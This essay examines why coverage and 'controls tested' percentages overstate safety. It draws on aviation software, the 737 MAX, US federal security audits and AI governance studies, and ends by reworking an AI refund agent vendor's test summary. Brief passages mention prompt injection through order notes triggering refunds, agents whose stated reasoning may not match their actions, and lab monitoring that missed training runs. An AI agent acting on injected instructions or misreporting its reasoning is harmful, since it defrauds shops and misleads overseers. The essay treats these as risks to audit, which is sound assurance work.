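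Google ran an experiment on part of the question. Ivanković, Petrović and colleagues (2024), in *Productive Coverage*, hid the coverage display for about 29,000 randomly chosen changes and left it on for about as many others. Random assignment gave both groups the same mix of teams and code complexity, so these differences do not bias the comparison. Coverage rose no more during review with the display than without it. Reviewers did work faster with the display, spending a median of 584 seconds actively reviewing, compared with 658 when it was hidden.

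The lack of an effect on coverage is weaker evidence against the displays than it seems. Most changes already had over 90% coverage when the review began, and Google's developers had been seeing these displays for a decade, so removing one wouldn't erase their habits. The experiment also measured only coverage and reviewing time, not bugs.

The same team then built a tool that comments on uncovered lines. It picks lines that resemble code other Google developers usually test, or code that runs often in production. Without a comment, tests for such lines improved during 8% of reviews. With one, they improved during 12% of reviews if nobody reacted to the comment and more than half if someone marked it as useful. Developers probably marked the comments they already meant to act on, so the smaller increase is the fairer estimate of a comment's effect. Even that increase shows that a reviewer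 can get more from a short list of important gaps than from a percentage that counts a log message and a payment equally.

### Coverage in aircraft software

Aviation is the best-known field in which regulators expect particular kinds of coverage. American and European regulators accept DO-178C, the 2011 successor to DO-178B, as a way to show that airborne software meets their rules. Engineers first work out how bad the effects of a failure could be. That assessment determines the software's level, and the level determines which coverage they must reach:

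| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Coverage of the code by tests |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | Line, branch and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | Line and branch |
| C | Major, such as a much higher workload for the crew | Line |
| D | Minor | None required |
| E | No effect on safety | None required |

MC/DC is a condition for approval of airborne software only at Level A, though Groce and colleagues mention it as a condition for airborne software in general. At Level D, engineers still have to test the software against its main requirements, but they don't have to measure which code the tests ran.

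At the higher levels, engineers measure coverage only after writing tests from the requirements, including tests with abnormal inputs. Suppose a programmer has added a branch to the refund filter that lets employees' own refunds skip review, and no requirement mentions it. Tests written from the requirements never use an employee's account, so branch coverage stays below 100% and the engineers have to find out why. They might then add a missing test, write a missing requirement, or delete the branch.

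The experiments included tools that generate tests only to raise coverage, and these often did poorly. Such a tool would instead find the extra branch, write a test for it with an employee's account and report 100% coverage, so nobody would have a reason to ask what the branch was for.

Coverage is also a small part of DO-178C. Only three of its 71 objectives for Level A software are the line, branch and MC/DC requirements. Others concern planning, the accuracy of the requirements, reviews of the design and code, and control over changes. For many of them, someone other than the author has to do the checking. DO-178C also doesn't convert coverage into a failure rate. A team that reaches 100% MC/DC has met one objective, but it can't conclude from that alone that its software fails less than once in a billion hours.

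MC/DC may deserve some credit for airliners' very good safety record, but we can't tell from the record how much. Level A software has to meet all the objectives, so there is no comparable fleet whose makers did everything except MC/DC. Airliners also have backup computers, trained pilots, regular maintenance and investigators who study each accident so that others don't repeat it. If one of these prevents the consequences of a software fault, the fault may never appear in the accident statistics.

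### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both aircraft had a software function called MCAS, which could move the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. On both flights the sensor reading was false, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

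The final report on the first crash, by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019), lists nine contributing factors, and untested code isn't one of them. Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction followed industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and the pilots' manuals and training didn't cover MCAS. Factors outside the design included a badly calibrated replacement sensor, incomplete maintenance records and the crew's handling of the emergency.

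One factor does resemble an ordinary software fault. The aircraft was supposed to alert the crew when its two sensors disagreed, but Boeing hadn't enabled the alert correctly. A test written from that requirement and run on the right configuration could have caught the error.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) examined the assumptions more closely. Boeing had used a simulator to see how pilots would cope if MCAS activated by mistake. The simulation moved the tail but left out the false sensor reading that would cause the movement. In a real failure, that reading also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots in the simulator had an easier problem than the crews of the two aircraft.

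A simplified version of the rule shows why coverage wouldn't have helped. In this version, MCAS acts if the flaps are up, the autopilot is off, and the sensor reading is above a limit. Four tests are enough for 100% MC/DC. Each test supplies a sensor reading, but none can reveal that the reading might be false, because the rule has no condition that checks this. Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors, but a coverage tool could list that comparison for testing only after somebody had decided it was needed.

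The assumptions about pilots also affect how much testing the guidance requires. Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would deal with it. Considered alone, a function in that class needs only line coverage. The computer that ran MCAS had other functions and may have met a stricter standard, but an optimistic assumption at the start can lower the requirements for all later work.

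In their final report on the second crash, published in 2022, Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. The American board agreed that MCAS was part of the cause, but said the report should also have covered how the crew managed the aircraft's trim and speed.

The shop's refund filter depends on a similar assumption, that an employee who receives an escalated refund will notice anything wrong with it. Engineers can test the filter at 99, 100 and 101 dollars, but those tests don't show whether the employee will notice a problem. The manager's covert test with planted refunds would check the assumption, provided the fakes arrived among a normal day's requests and interruptions. A quiet trial with one suspicious refund on the screen would have the same flaw as Boeing's simulator tests.

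## Tested controls and failures in audited organisations

A company that reports the share of its AI controls it has tested is following the US government, which for years reported the same measure for its computer systems. The federal figures are the closest historical test of the claim, because auditors examined many of the same agencies and published their findings.

### 93% of federal systems

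The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA) told agencies to test the security controls of their major systems at least once a year. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) collected the results and passed them to Congress. OMB's *Fiscal Year 2008 Report to Congress* gives these figures for the major agencies, of which there were 25 in 2008:

| Fiscal year | Systems on the agencies' lists | Share with tested controls |
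|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 7,957 | 60% |
| 2003 | 7,998 | 64% |
| 2004 | 8,623 | 76% |
| 2005 | 10,289 | 72% |
| 2006 | 10,595 | 88% |
| 2007 | 10,304 | 95% |
| 2008 | 10,679 | 93% |

The agencies tested about twice as many systems in 2008 as in 2002. Of the 709 systems they did not test in 2008, they had classed 403 as low-impact and only 58 as high-impact, so weighting the systems by harm would probably not have lowered the figure.

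The percentage counts systems, each of which has many controls. An agency could report 100% whether it tested every control on each system or only a few.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, looked at the same year. In July 2009, GAO's *Information Security* (2009) reported that 20 of 24 major agencies had declared their own information security controls seriously inadequate. Seven called the problem a material weakness, the worse of two official grades, and 13 called it a significant deficiency. (GAO left out the Smithsonian Institution, which OMB counted as a 25th agency.)

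The 93% covers all the systems on the agencies' lists, whereas the 20 agencies were describing controls over their financial systems and information, according to a summary of GAO's testimony in Health Imaging's *GAO*. But GAO's wider review also found weaknesses in access controls, which limit who can read or change data, at 23 of the 24 agencies. That review drew on GAO's own audits and those of the inspectors general, the independent watchdogs inside each agency.

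### Do the two figures conflict?

The two figures could both be true of a government that tested well, because a good test finds weaknesses and an agency that finds one ought to declare it. Perhaps the agencies knew about their problems because they had tested 93% of their systems, but hadn't fixed them yet.

Counting agencies also exaggerates the problem. The 24 agencies had about 441 systems each on average. If every system had only a 1% chance of a serious weakness, independently of the others, the chance that an agency of that size had at least one would be:

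1 − 0.99⁴⁴¹ ≈ 99%

Nearly every agency would then have a weakness even though 99% of systems were sound, so "23 of 24" is weak evidence about the typical system. This reasoning doesn't explain the seven agencies that reported a material weakness, because a material weakness is a judgment about an agency's controls as a whole.

The better evidence is about the tests themselves. At one agency, GAO found vulnerabilities in a major application and in the mainframe that the agency's own tests had missed. Some of the mainframe vulnerabilities could have let unauthorised people read, change or delete data. At another agency, the inspector general reported that the people responsible for systems had only reviewed documents, although NIST's guidance suggests interviewing staff and testing samples. Two inspectors general found that their agencies hadn't always tested systems every year, and one found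 test results missing from the records.

Repairs had the same problem. Some agencies told GAO they had corrected a weakness, and GAO's auditors went back and found it still there.

GAO didn't estimate how common weak tests were across the government, so nobody can work out a detection rate from these examples. They do show that the 93% included both real tests and readings of paperwork, and that Congress couldn't distinguish the two from the published figure.

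Reported security incidents tripled over the same period, from 5,503 in 2006 to 16,843 in 2008. This increase doesn't show that testing worked, but it is also weak evidence against the tests, because attacks were increasing everywhere, agencies may have become better at noticing and reporting them, and about a third of the reports were still under investigation.

### When inspectors checked the figures

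OMB also asked the inspectors general to rate how well their agencies "certified and accredited" systems, a process in which someone evaluates a system's controls and a senior official then formally accepts the remaining risk. Agencies reported completing this process for 96% of systems, and 23 of the 25 inspectors general rated it satisfactory or better.

The Department of Defense, one of the exceptions, reported certifying more than 90% of its systems, but its inspector general rated the process "failing" and put its inventory of systems in the lowest band for completeness, at most 50%. If an agency lists half its systems and tests 93% of those but none of the unlisted ones, it has tested about 47% of all its systems. Eleven inspectors general found weaknesses in how their agencies kept inventories, and one said headquarters relied on an "honor system" for the agency's components to report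 their systems.

Even the favourable ratings were hard to interpret. OMB hadn't defined "satisfactory" or "poor", and GAO found that the inspectors general based their grades on different things. Seventeen of them reported specific weaknesses in a process that most of them had rated satisfactory or better.

When agencies and inspectors general answered the same question, the agencies were more optimistic. OMB asked how often an agency applied standard security settings to its computers. Twelve agencies but only six inspectors general chose the top band, 96% to 100% of the time. One agency and seven inspectors general chose the bottom band, 50% or less. The inspectors general had less reason to overstate compliance, but the disagreements don't prove they were right.

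### Compliance, effectiveness and impact

GAO published a second report with the same main title in September. GAO's *Information Security* (2009) drew on interviews with 14 organisations known for measuring security well, including banks, universities and manufacturers, and on advice from outside experts. It sorted security measures into three types and then classified the 24 measures that OMB required of every agency:

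| Type of measure | What it captures | An example from GAO | Number among OMB's 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Whether a required control or activity is in place | Share of managers who have reviewed their employees' access rights | 18 |
| Control effectiveness | How well a particular control does its job | Share of staff fooled by a simulated phishing email | 3 |
| Program impact | How much the whole security programme reduces risk | A bank's overall exposure to malicious software | 3 |

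The percentage of systems with tested controls measured compliance, because agencies reported only that a test had taken place. GAO pointed out that OMB had no measure of the quality of the tests or of whether the tested controls worked. The inspectors general graded certification, which was supposed to include testing, but they could leave the tests out of that grade.

Some of the measures of effectiveness that GAO describes are better than others. A simulated phishing email, like the covert tests of people described earlier, comes close to measuring a detection rate. A telecommunications company instead counted how many systems it patched with the latest software repairs within 30 days. Fast patching is useful, but this figure measures how promptly people did the work, not how many attacks it stopped.

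Impact is even harder to measure. The bank in GAO's example roughly estimated how exposed it was at any time by combining the share of its computers with up-to-date antivirus software and the number of hours it took to install new patches everywhere. This estimate was still based on two activities, and the bank would have had to compare it with actual infections to learn whether it predicted them.

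GAO advised agencies to keep using compliance measures, which show where a required control is missing, but to move towards measures of effectiveness and impact as their security programmes matured. In 2009, effectiveness measures made up less than a quarter of the total at 19 of the 24 agencies, and 16 agencies had no impact measures.

### What replaced the percentage

OMB largely accepted the criticism. In response to GAO's July report, Vivek Kundra, the government's chief information officer, said that the existing measures were "trailing, rather than leading, indicators" and that the government needed ones that revealed possible vulnerabilities as they arose. The reporting system was also clumsy, with more than 160 agencies sending over 200 spreadsheets a year.

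The replacement came in April 2010, when *FY 2010 Reporting Instructions for the Federal Information Security Management Act* (Zients, Kundra and Schmidt, 2010) instructed agencies to send summary data straight from their security software, first quarterly and then monthly from January 2011. Agencies also had to answer questions about their security, and a team of government specialists would interview each agency about the threats it faced. The memo's stated aim was to move away from "a culture of paperwork reports".

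Automated monitoring can detect a missing patch within hours, while annual tests can't keep up with changes at that speed. To improve the figure, a manager has to install the patch or tamper with the data. OMB's *Fiscal Year 2010 FISMA Report to Congress* lists the shift from periodic reviews to continuous monitoring among the year's achievements.

TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on New OMB FISMA Memo* (2010), a post by a practitioner whose security blog had criticised FISMA for five years, welcomed the change but warned that "control monitoring is not threat monitoring". An agency can know that every control is working and still not know that an intruder is in its systems. The first data feeds covered subjects such as hardware, software, outside connections and training, which would help mainly with monitoring controls.

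For 2015, OMB added outcome-oriented measures, including some for defences against phishing and malicious software, but kept the compliance measures. Several years later, an OMB official was again promising that new guidance would help agencies "focus less on compliance-based activities", as quoted in MeriTalk's *New OMB FISMA Guidance Keys on Cyber EO, Testing, Automation, CDM*. Compliance measures are evidently hard to give up, because compliance is easy to count and an agency has more control over it than over its attackers.

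Inspectors general now rate the maturity of each agency's security programme, on a scale from improvised practices to ones the agency measures and keeps improving. OMB's *FY 2025 IG FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025) sets out the questions. Even tiny agencies go through this. Treasury OIG's *FY26 Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council FISMA Evaluation Report* (2026), for example, used 20 core metrics and 5 supplemental ones.

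Under the new ratings, inspectors general judged only 7 of 23 civilian agencies to have effective programmes in 2020, GAO reported, and GAO's *Cybersecurity* gives 8 of 23 for 2022. That is about a third, whereas the old percentage was 93% in 2008. The old percentage counted systems tested rather than effective programmes, so the drop doesn't mean security got worse.

The new figure also depends on which agencies are counted. According to CIGIE (2024), the council to which the inspectors general belong, about 60% of agencies had effective programmes throughout 2020 to 2023. The council's figure is probably higher because it includes many smaller agencies. GAO found that unclear guidance had made the ratings imprecise. An inspector general's judgment of a whole programme is still closer to what Congress wanted to know than a count of tests, but it doesn't give the probability of a breach.

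### Do better controls mean fewer incidents?

The federal record has no comparison group. To learn whether controls prevent harm, researchers would need to compare similar organisations with and without them, which has proved difficult.

*SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (2021), a research review by Daniel Woods and Rainer Böhme, reports that simple comparisons often make security look harmful. In some studies, organisations that spent more on security or installed more updates had more break-ins. Woods and Böhme attribute such results to differences in threat (how hard attackers try) and exposure (how much an organisation has for them to attack). A bank can have more break-ins than a bakery despite much better security, just as the shop's tested payment programs had more bugs than its untested label programs.

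Woods and Böhme found that when studies accounted for threat and exposure, the level of security did help explain who got hacked, especially when the studies measured security in several ways. This makes sense because a single indicator, such as whether a company has a security policy, can be a poor guide to how well it protects itself.

The most encouraging figure for a certificate comes from Cyber Essentials, a scheme backed by the British government. The government says that organisations with the scheme's five basic technical controls in place make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. The controls are firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on user accounts, and protection against malicious software. For the basic certificate, a company answers a questionnaire, which an assessor reviews. For the higher certificate, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the company's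 systems.

Selection could explain part of this. A company that applies for a certificate probably has someone who cares about security, and might have had fewer claims anyway. Small British companies can also get insurance automatically with the certificate, and some may forget they have it and never claim.

But selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole difference. If the controls did nothing, a 92% reduction would mean that certified organisations were already 12 or 13 times less likely to claim for other reasons. Suppose they would have claimed a third as often as uncertified organisations even without the controls. For every 100 claims from a group of uncertified organisations, a certified group of the same size would then have made 33 without the controls. The certified group actually made 8, so the controls would still have prevented about three quarters of its claims.

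The benefit also has a plausible explanation. Much of the crime against small businesses is opportunistic, using known flaws or stolen passwords against whichever company is exposed, and the five controls directly address those methods. It is reasonable to expect much less benefit against a skilled attacker who has chosen a particular target, or from a certificate whose controls are only loosely related to the harm.

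Insurers can link controls to losses because they have data on both. In *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Hardening, which means removing unneeded functions and insecure settings from computers, had the strongest result. Organisations that did this systematically were five to six times less likely to be successfully attacked. Only about a quarter of organisations patched serious flaws within a week, and they were about half as likely to be successfully attacked.

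One control, multifactor authentication, which requires something besides a password, helped noticeably only when organisations used it for all remote logins, all administrator accounts and all sensitive data. If a company protects 95% of its 200 accounts, a thief with a list of stolen passwords can try every account and needs to get into only one of the 10 left unprotected. Protecting the last 5% may therefore matter more than protecting the first 50%.

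Companies fill in these questionnaires to get insurance, so they may exaggerate. This would usually make controls look less effective than they are, because some companies that claim to have a control don't. Selection makes controls look more effective, as it does for Cyber Essentials. The studies give good reason to think some controls work, especially simple technical ones. They don't show that the percentage of controls an organisation has tested predicts its losses, because they compare controls that are in place, not percentages tested.

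### Two reviews of the same companies

New York City has one of the first laws requiring audits of AI systems. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have the tool independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

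In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how well the department was doing this. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

Both reviews covered every company on the list, so both had 100% coverage. If all 17 potential cases were real and included the one the department had found, the department's detection rate was at most about 6%. The cases were only potential because the auditors weren't deciding whether a company had broken the law. But even if only five were real, the department would have missed at least four of them.

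An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024) by Lucas Wright and colleagues, checked the websites of 391 employers and found bias audits from 18. The other 373 were not necessarily breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether a tool plays a big enough part in their decisions for the law to apply. An employer with no audit may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't calculate a compliance rate because nobody has a list of the employers that should comply.

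Scope can also be a problem within AI companies. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that one laboratory's monitoring had not covered some training runs.

### 480 AI incidents and a projection from 24

In a larger study, *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) tried to find out whether governance works by starting with failures. They took 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and failures, and kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 after removing others, such as scams and copyright disputes. They then used automated text analysis to look for signs that the organisations involved had followed rules in the EU's AI Act, its data protection law (GDPR) and NIST's voluntary framework for AI risk.

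For 77% of the incidents, they found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires after a high-risk system goes into use. People outside the organisation had discovered the problem in 456 cases, and internal monitoring had discovered it in only 24. The two groups looked very different:

| How the incident came to light | Incidents | At least partly compliant with Article 72 | High or moderate alignment with NIST's framework |
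|---|---|---|---|
| Internal monitoring | 24 | 87.5% | 95.8% |
| Someone outside | 456 | 5.3% | 58.1% |

Mumtaz and colleagues use the 24 incidents as an example of what good governance could achieve. They suggest that compliance with the AI Act could rise from below 10% to above 85% if every organisation monitored its systems as those in the incidents did.

The 87.5% is 21 of 24 incidents, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 97%. The small sample is the lesser problem, since even 68% would be far above 5.3%. The difference is also very unlikely to be due to chance, according to a statistical test in the paper.

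The scoring is more troubling, because internal detection helped determine the compliance score it was supposed to predict. To decide whether an organisation had complied with Article 72, the researchers looked at how the incident was detected and searched the reports for words about monitoring. They then compared compliance between incidents that internal monitoring had detected and those it hadn't. Some of the gap may be real, but the study can't show how much.

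The researchers also acknowledge that organisations that monitor their systems may be better run in general, and that a problem a company finds and fixes quietly may never reach a public database. They say the projection is best read as an argument about priorities and is not an estimate of cause and effect. They intend their scores as signs of compliance in public reports, not legal verdicts. The EU adopted the AI Act only in June 2024, so incidents from 2020 could not have broken it.

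The study found signs of a data protection impact assessment, a document in which an organisation considers the risks to people's data, in only 0.4% of incidents. But public reports are poor evidence of whether these documents exist, because journalists seldom mention them. The percentage also seems to have the wrong denominator. It matches 2 of all 480 incidents, although the researchers thought GDPR applied to only 219 of them.

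The main difficulty would remain even with perfect scoring, because every case in the database is a failure, including the 24 that internal monitoring detected. Suppose that 1,000 companies monitor their AI systems and 24 of them have a public incident, while 456 of 1,000 companies that don't monitor theirs have one. Monitoring would look very valuable. But if only 50 companies monitored their systems and 24 of them had incidents, compared with 456 of 10,000 others, monitoring would look harmful. The study would contain the same 480 incidents in both cases. To estimate how much monitoring reduces harm, a study would also have to count the systems that didn't fail.

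Outsiders found 95% of the incidents in the study, which is still a useful warning about relying on organisations to report their own problems. That share is probably too high for AI failures in general, because the study leaves out failures that organisations fixed quietly, but it shows that many publicly known failures got past whatever monitoring the organisation had.

### When the percentage becomes a target

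The percentage of controls tested can be a fair measure of testing, but it stops being one once people's jobs depend on it, because there are many ways to raise the figure without reducing risk. This is an example of the economist Charles Goodhart's observation, usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Suppose an auditor has 100 days to test 100 controls, 10 of which are faulty. A quick test takes one day and detects 30% of faults. A thorough one takes two and a half days and detects 90%. The auditor could run quick tests on everything or thorough tests on 40 controls chosen at random:

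| Plan | Control coverage | Faulty controls tested, on average | Faults found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick tests of all 100 controls | 100% | 10 | 3.0 |
| Thorough tests of 40 controls | 40% | 4 | 3.6 |

The second plan finds more faults, and would find even more if the auditor chose the riskiest 40 controls. But an auditor whose bonus depends on coverage will choose the first plan, and can do so without anyone lying.

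Federal agencies faced this kind of pressure. OMB set a threshold of 100% for certifying systems, and agencies told GAO that they mostly measured compliance because OMB asked for it. About half of the compliance measures they used were OMB's own. The officials who replaced the old measures described metrics as "a policy statement" about where agencies should put their resources. Among the organisations that GAO held up as examples, one financial institution also held managers responsible for compliance levels of at least 95%, and another company considered such results when deciding on promotions.

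Targets can also do good. Between 2002 and 2007 the share of federal systems with tested controls rose from 60% to 95%, and some of those tests must have found problems that would otherwise have been missed. An agency that tests nothing is usually better off with a crude target than with none. The benefit shrinks as the figure approaches 100%, where the remaining systems are often the hardest to test and the easiest to reclassify. Nobody measured the quality of the federal tests, so we can't tell whether it fell as the percentage rose.

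At worst, people may invent the evidence. Delve is an American startup that sells software for obtaining security and privacy certificates, including SOC 2 reports. In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged that Delve had told clients they were 100% compliant on the basis of fabricated evidence, such as records of meetings and tests that never took place. Delve denied this, saying that it provided templates and software for organising evidence and that independent auditors issued the final reports. In April, Delve and Y Combinator, the startup programme that had backed it, ended their relationship.

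The allegations may be partly or wholly wrong, but the commercial pressure they describe is real. A company that needs a certificate to win a customer wants it quickly and pays the firms that help it get one, as companies do with AIUC-1, while the customer sees only the result. A record of an invented test would raise control coverage as much as a record of a real one, and an auditor who only inspects documents might accept both. An auditor who repeated some of the tests would be much more likely to discover the difference.

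## How to report coverage without implying low risk

Suppose a company supplies refund agents to online shops and advertises "96% of controls tested". It started with a catalogue of 120 controls, excluded 20, and tested 96 of the remaining 100. The claim is accurate, but a busy buyer may take it to mean that little can go wrong. A fuller summary would fit on one page, and the company already has much of the information for it.

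NIST's *Measurement Guide for Information Security Volume 1* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024) sorts security measures into four types. Three resemble GAO's: implementation (which GAO called compliance), effectiveness and impact. The fourth, efficiency, concerns speed, such as how quickly people deal with a problem.

"96% of controls tested" is an implementation measure, because it shows only that the testing took place. Like GAO, Schroeder and colleagues expect organisations to keep such measures and add the other types over time. The 96% figure can therefore stay in the summary, as long as other figures appear next to it.

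### The list and its exclusions

A reader who sees "96%" will probably assume it means 96% of everything relevant. To prevent this, the summary should give the source and date of the list of controls and a reason for every exclusion. Schroeder and colleagues recommend recording what is out of scope so that readers can distinguish the total risk from the part being measured.

The company used an industry catalogue from March 2026. It excluded 11 controls that it says belong to the supplier of the underlying AI model, 6 that it considers irrelevant to refunds, and 3 that testers could try only on live payments. With these counts, readers can calculate their own percentage. Coverage is 80% of the whole catalogue, or 84% (96 of 114) if a reader agrees that the six are irrelevant but includes the rest.

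The buyer should ask about the three live-payment controls, because a control that is awkward to test may still be important. For the 11 supplier controls, the company could refer readers to the supplier's own results. In its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommends both better disclosure by suppliers and separate checks by each institution that uses their systems, and says that neither can replace the other.

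A list of controls can't include a control that nobody thought of, so the summary should also list harms that no control addresses. The company's list might include fraud spread over many customer accounts, which a refund limit per customer would miss, and a bad model update that affects every shop on the same day. An empty list could mean that no such harms exist or that nobody looked for them, so the company should say how it searched, for example "two outside reviewers, four days".

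Near misses are a good source for the list of harms that no control covers. AIUC suggests that financial institutions share records of incidents and near misses in a common format, including which control prevented or limited the loss. If a shop avoided a loss only because an employee happened to look at the right screen, it has found a harm to add to the list.

### Depth of testing

"Tested" suggests that somebody tried to make each control fail. In fact, the testers attacked only 10 of the 96, for instance by trying to trick the agent into paying. They performed another 26 again themselves, and for the other 60 they only read documents:

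| What the testers did | Controls | Passed | Failed | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read documents | 60 | 56 | 1 | 3 |
| Performed the control again | 26 | 22 | 4 | 0 |
| Attacked the control | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

NIST's *Special Publication 800-53A* has a more detailed vocabulary for this. An assessor can examine a control, interview people about it, or test it, each at a basic, focused, or comprehensive level of depth. A basic test requires no knowledge of how the control works inside, while a comprehensive test uses detailed knowledge of it, including the source code. According to NIST, a basic assessment shows whether a control is in place and free of obvious errors. A focused assessment adds some confidence that the control operates as intended, and a comprehensive one adds confidence that it does so consistently over time.

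These definitions come from Revision 4. Pillitteri's Revision 5 has replaced it, but *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) still uses depth to describe how rigorous an assessment is.

Depth and method are both worth reporting. NIST uses nearly the same wording for all three methods, so a comprehensive interview seems to support the same conclusion as a comprehensive test. The PCAOB is more cautious and doesn't let auditors rely on interviews alone. Reading code can sometimes catch errors that tests miss. A careful engineer who compares the refund filter's four lines of code with the shop's rule will notice that the filter wrongly allows a refund of exactly $100. Basic tests at $50 and $200 would not reveal this error.

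Even "read documents" can describe different levels of scrutiny. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview* distinguishes reviewing a document, which means looking for the required content and obvious errors, from studying it and from analysing it thoroughly. An auditor who writes "reviewed" in this sense tells the reader fairly precisely how closely they examined the document.

NIST also has an attribute called coverage, but it means the breadth of the work on a single control, such as how many people the assessor interviewed or machines they tested. The company's agent runs in 200 shops, and the testers performed the 26 controls again in only three. The summary should include this, because a control that passed in those three shops could be switched off in another.

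AIUC warns that an AI agent's account of its own reasoning may not match what the agent did. It advises institutions to rely on records of inputs, tool use, approvals and results, and to treat the agent's explanations as unverified.

The summary should state how much effort went into attacking the controls that survived. NIST regards penetration testing, in which assessors imitate attackers, more as a way to find weaknesses and learn how much work an attacker would need than as a way to verify a control. "Two people attacked for five days with full access to the agent's instructions" is much better evidence than "passed".

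### Failures and repairs

Readers may also assume that a tested control passed. Nine of the 96 failed, and three results were undecided. Ross and Pillitteri explain that an assessor may withhold a pass because they had too little information to decide. In a table with only two columns, the company would have to count such cases as passes or failures, and most companies would prefer passes.

NIST describes assessment as an "information-gathering activity", which reduces risk only if somebody acts on the information. The company repaired seven of the nine faults. The testers retested five of the seven repaired controls and all five passed, so two repairs are unconfirmed and two faults remain open. The difference between a reported repair and a confirmed one matters, as GAO found when it checked the repairs that federal agencies had reported.

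The failure rate rises from 2% for controls whose documents the testers read to 15% for those they performed again and 40% for those they attacked. This may be because deeper tests find more faults. If the 60 controls tested by reading had the same fault rate as the 26 performed again, about nine would be faulty, but reading revealed only one. The testers may instead have saved the deeper tests for the controls they doubted most, in which case the 60 would have a lower fault rate. The company could find out by performing a random sample of the 60 again.

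### Planted faults

A control can pass its test and still have a fault, which readers can easily overlook. To show how reliable a pass is, the summary should report how many planted faults the testers caught. They caught 12 of 20, or 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%.

Readers can use this to estimate what the testers missed. If real faults were as easy to catch as planted ones, the nine real faults they found would suggest a total of about 15, leaving about six undetected. The ends of the interval give a range of 2 to 16 undetected faults. Planted bugs have sometimes been much easier to find than real ones, so the true number could be even higher.

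The company should say who planted the faults and give a few examples. Once it has enough faults, it should also report a separate rate for each depth of testing. The 12 of 20 could be 3 out of 10 where testers only read documents and 9 out of 10 where they did more. But with only 10 faults in each group, the intervals would be about 7% to 65% for the first group and 56% to 100% for the second.

### Untested controls, by harm

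The four untested controls make up 4% of those in scope, which sounds negligible. They should come near the top of the summary, in order of the harm they guard against:

| Untested control | Estimated harm it guards against, per year |
|---|---|
| Refund limit per customer | $400,000 |
| Emergency shutdown of the agent | $60,000 |
| Alert when the supplier changes the model | $20,000 |
| Check on the wording of apology emails | $1,000 |

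Such estimates are rough, but AIUC lists facts that help, including how large and fast an agent's transactions can be and how long it takes to detect, contain and reverse a mistake. Suppose the agent can pay 50 refunds an hour of up to $99 each without review. If it malfunctions, the company could lose about $5,000 an hour. Without a working shutdown, staff might need two days to stop it, and the company could lose about $240,000. If the company expects this once in four years, the shutdown guards against an average loss of about $60,000 a year.

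The order of the controls is more reliable than the estimated amounts. The refund limit stays first even if every estimate is wrong by a factor of two, so it is the best control to test next.

### Version, expiry and independence

The summary should name the agent's version, the test dates, and the events that would make the results out of date, because a buyer in January may assume that a September result still applies. AIUC lists many such events, including a new model, new instructions or tools, a different approval threshold, new kinds of customer, and a serious incident. It recommends working out which controls each event affects and retesting those. A new model would mean repeating the attacks on the agent, but probably not the checks on how long the company stores invoices.

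The last field, independence, should say who chose the list and the exclusions, who ran the tests, who paid, and what else the testers sell to the company. Schroeder and colleagues recommend that, where possible, different people collect and own the data, though they accept that small organisations may not manage this. If the company under test paid, buyers have a reason to look harder at the exclusions and at the 60 controls that the company's own staff checked only on paper, though the payment doesn't make the results wrong.

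### The claim, rewritten

With all the fields filled in, the company's summary would look like this:

| Field | Summary |
|---|---|
| Open faults | Instructions hidden in order notes can trigger refunds. Staff at one shop approve escalated refunds without reading them. |
| Untested controls, by yearly harm | Refund limit per customer ($400,000), emergency shutdown ($60,000), alert about model changes ($20,000), wording of apology emails ($1,000). |
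| Harms with no control | Fraud spread over many accounts, and a bad model update that affects every shop at once. Two outside reviewers searched for four days. |
| List | Industry catalogue of March 2026, with 120 controls. We excluded 20: 11 belong to our model supplier, 6 do not concern refunds, and 3 need live payments. |
| Tests | We tested 96 controls: 60 by reading documents, 26 by performing them again in 3 of 200 shops, and 10 by attack (two people, five days). |
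| Results | 84 passed, 9 failed and 3 were undecided. We repaired 7 faults, and new tests confirmed 5 of the repairs. |
| Detection rate | Testers caught 12 of 20 planted faults (60%, with a 95% interval of 36% to 81%). |
| System and expiry | Version 4.2, which we tested in September 2026. Results expire on 31 March 2027, or earlier if the model, tools or refund limits change. |
| Independence | We chose the scope and paid for the tests. Our own staff read the documents, and an outside firm did the rest. |

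This sentence should follow the table: "These results do not show how likely the agent is to cause a loss in your shop, and controls that passed may still have faults."

An advertisement has no room for a table, but a company could write, "We tested 96 of the 120 controls in an industry catalogue, 60 of them only by reading documents, and our testers caught 12 of 20 planted faults." Companies probably avoid this wording because it is less impressive than "96% of controls tested".

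### From results to an argument

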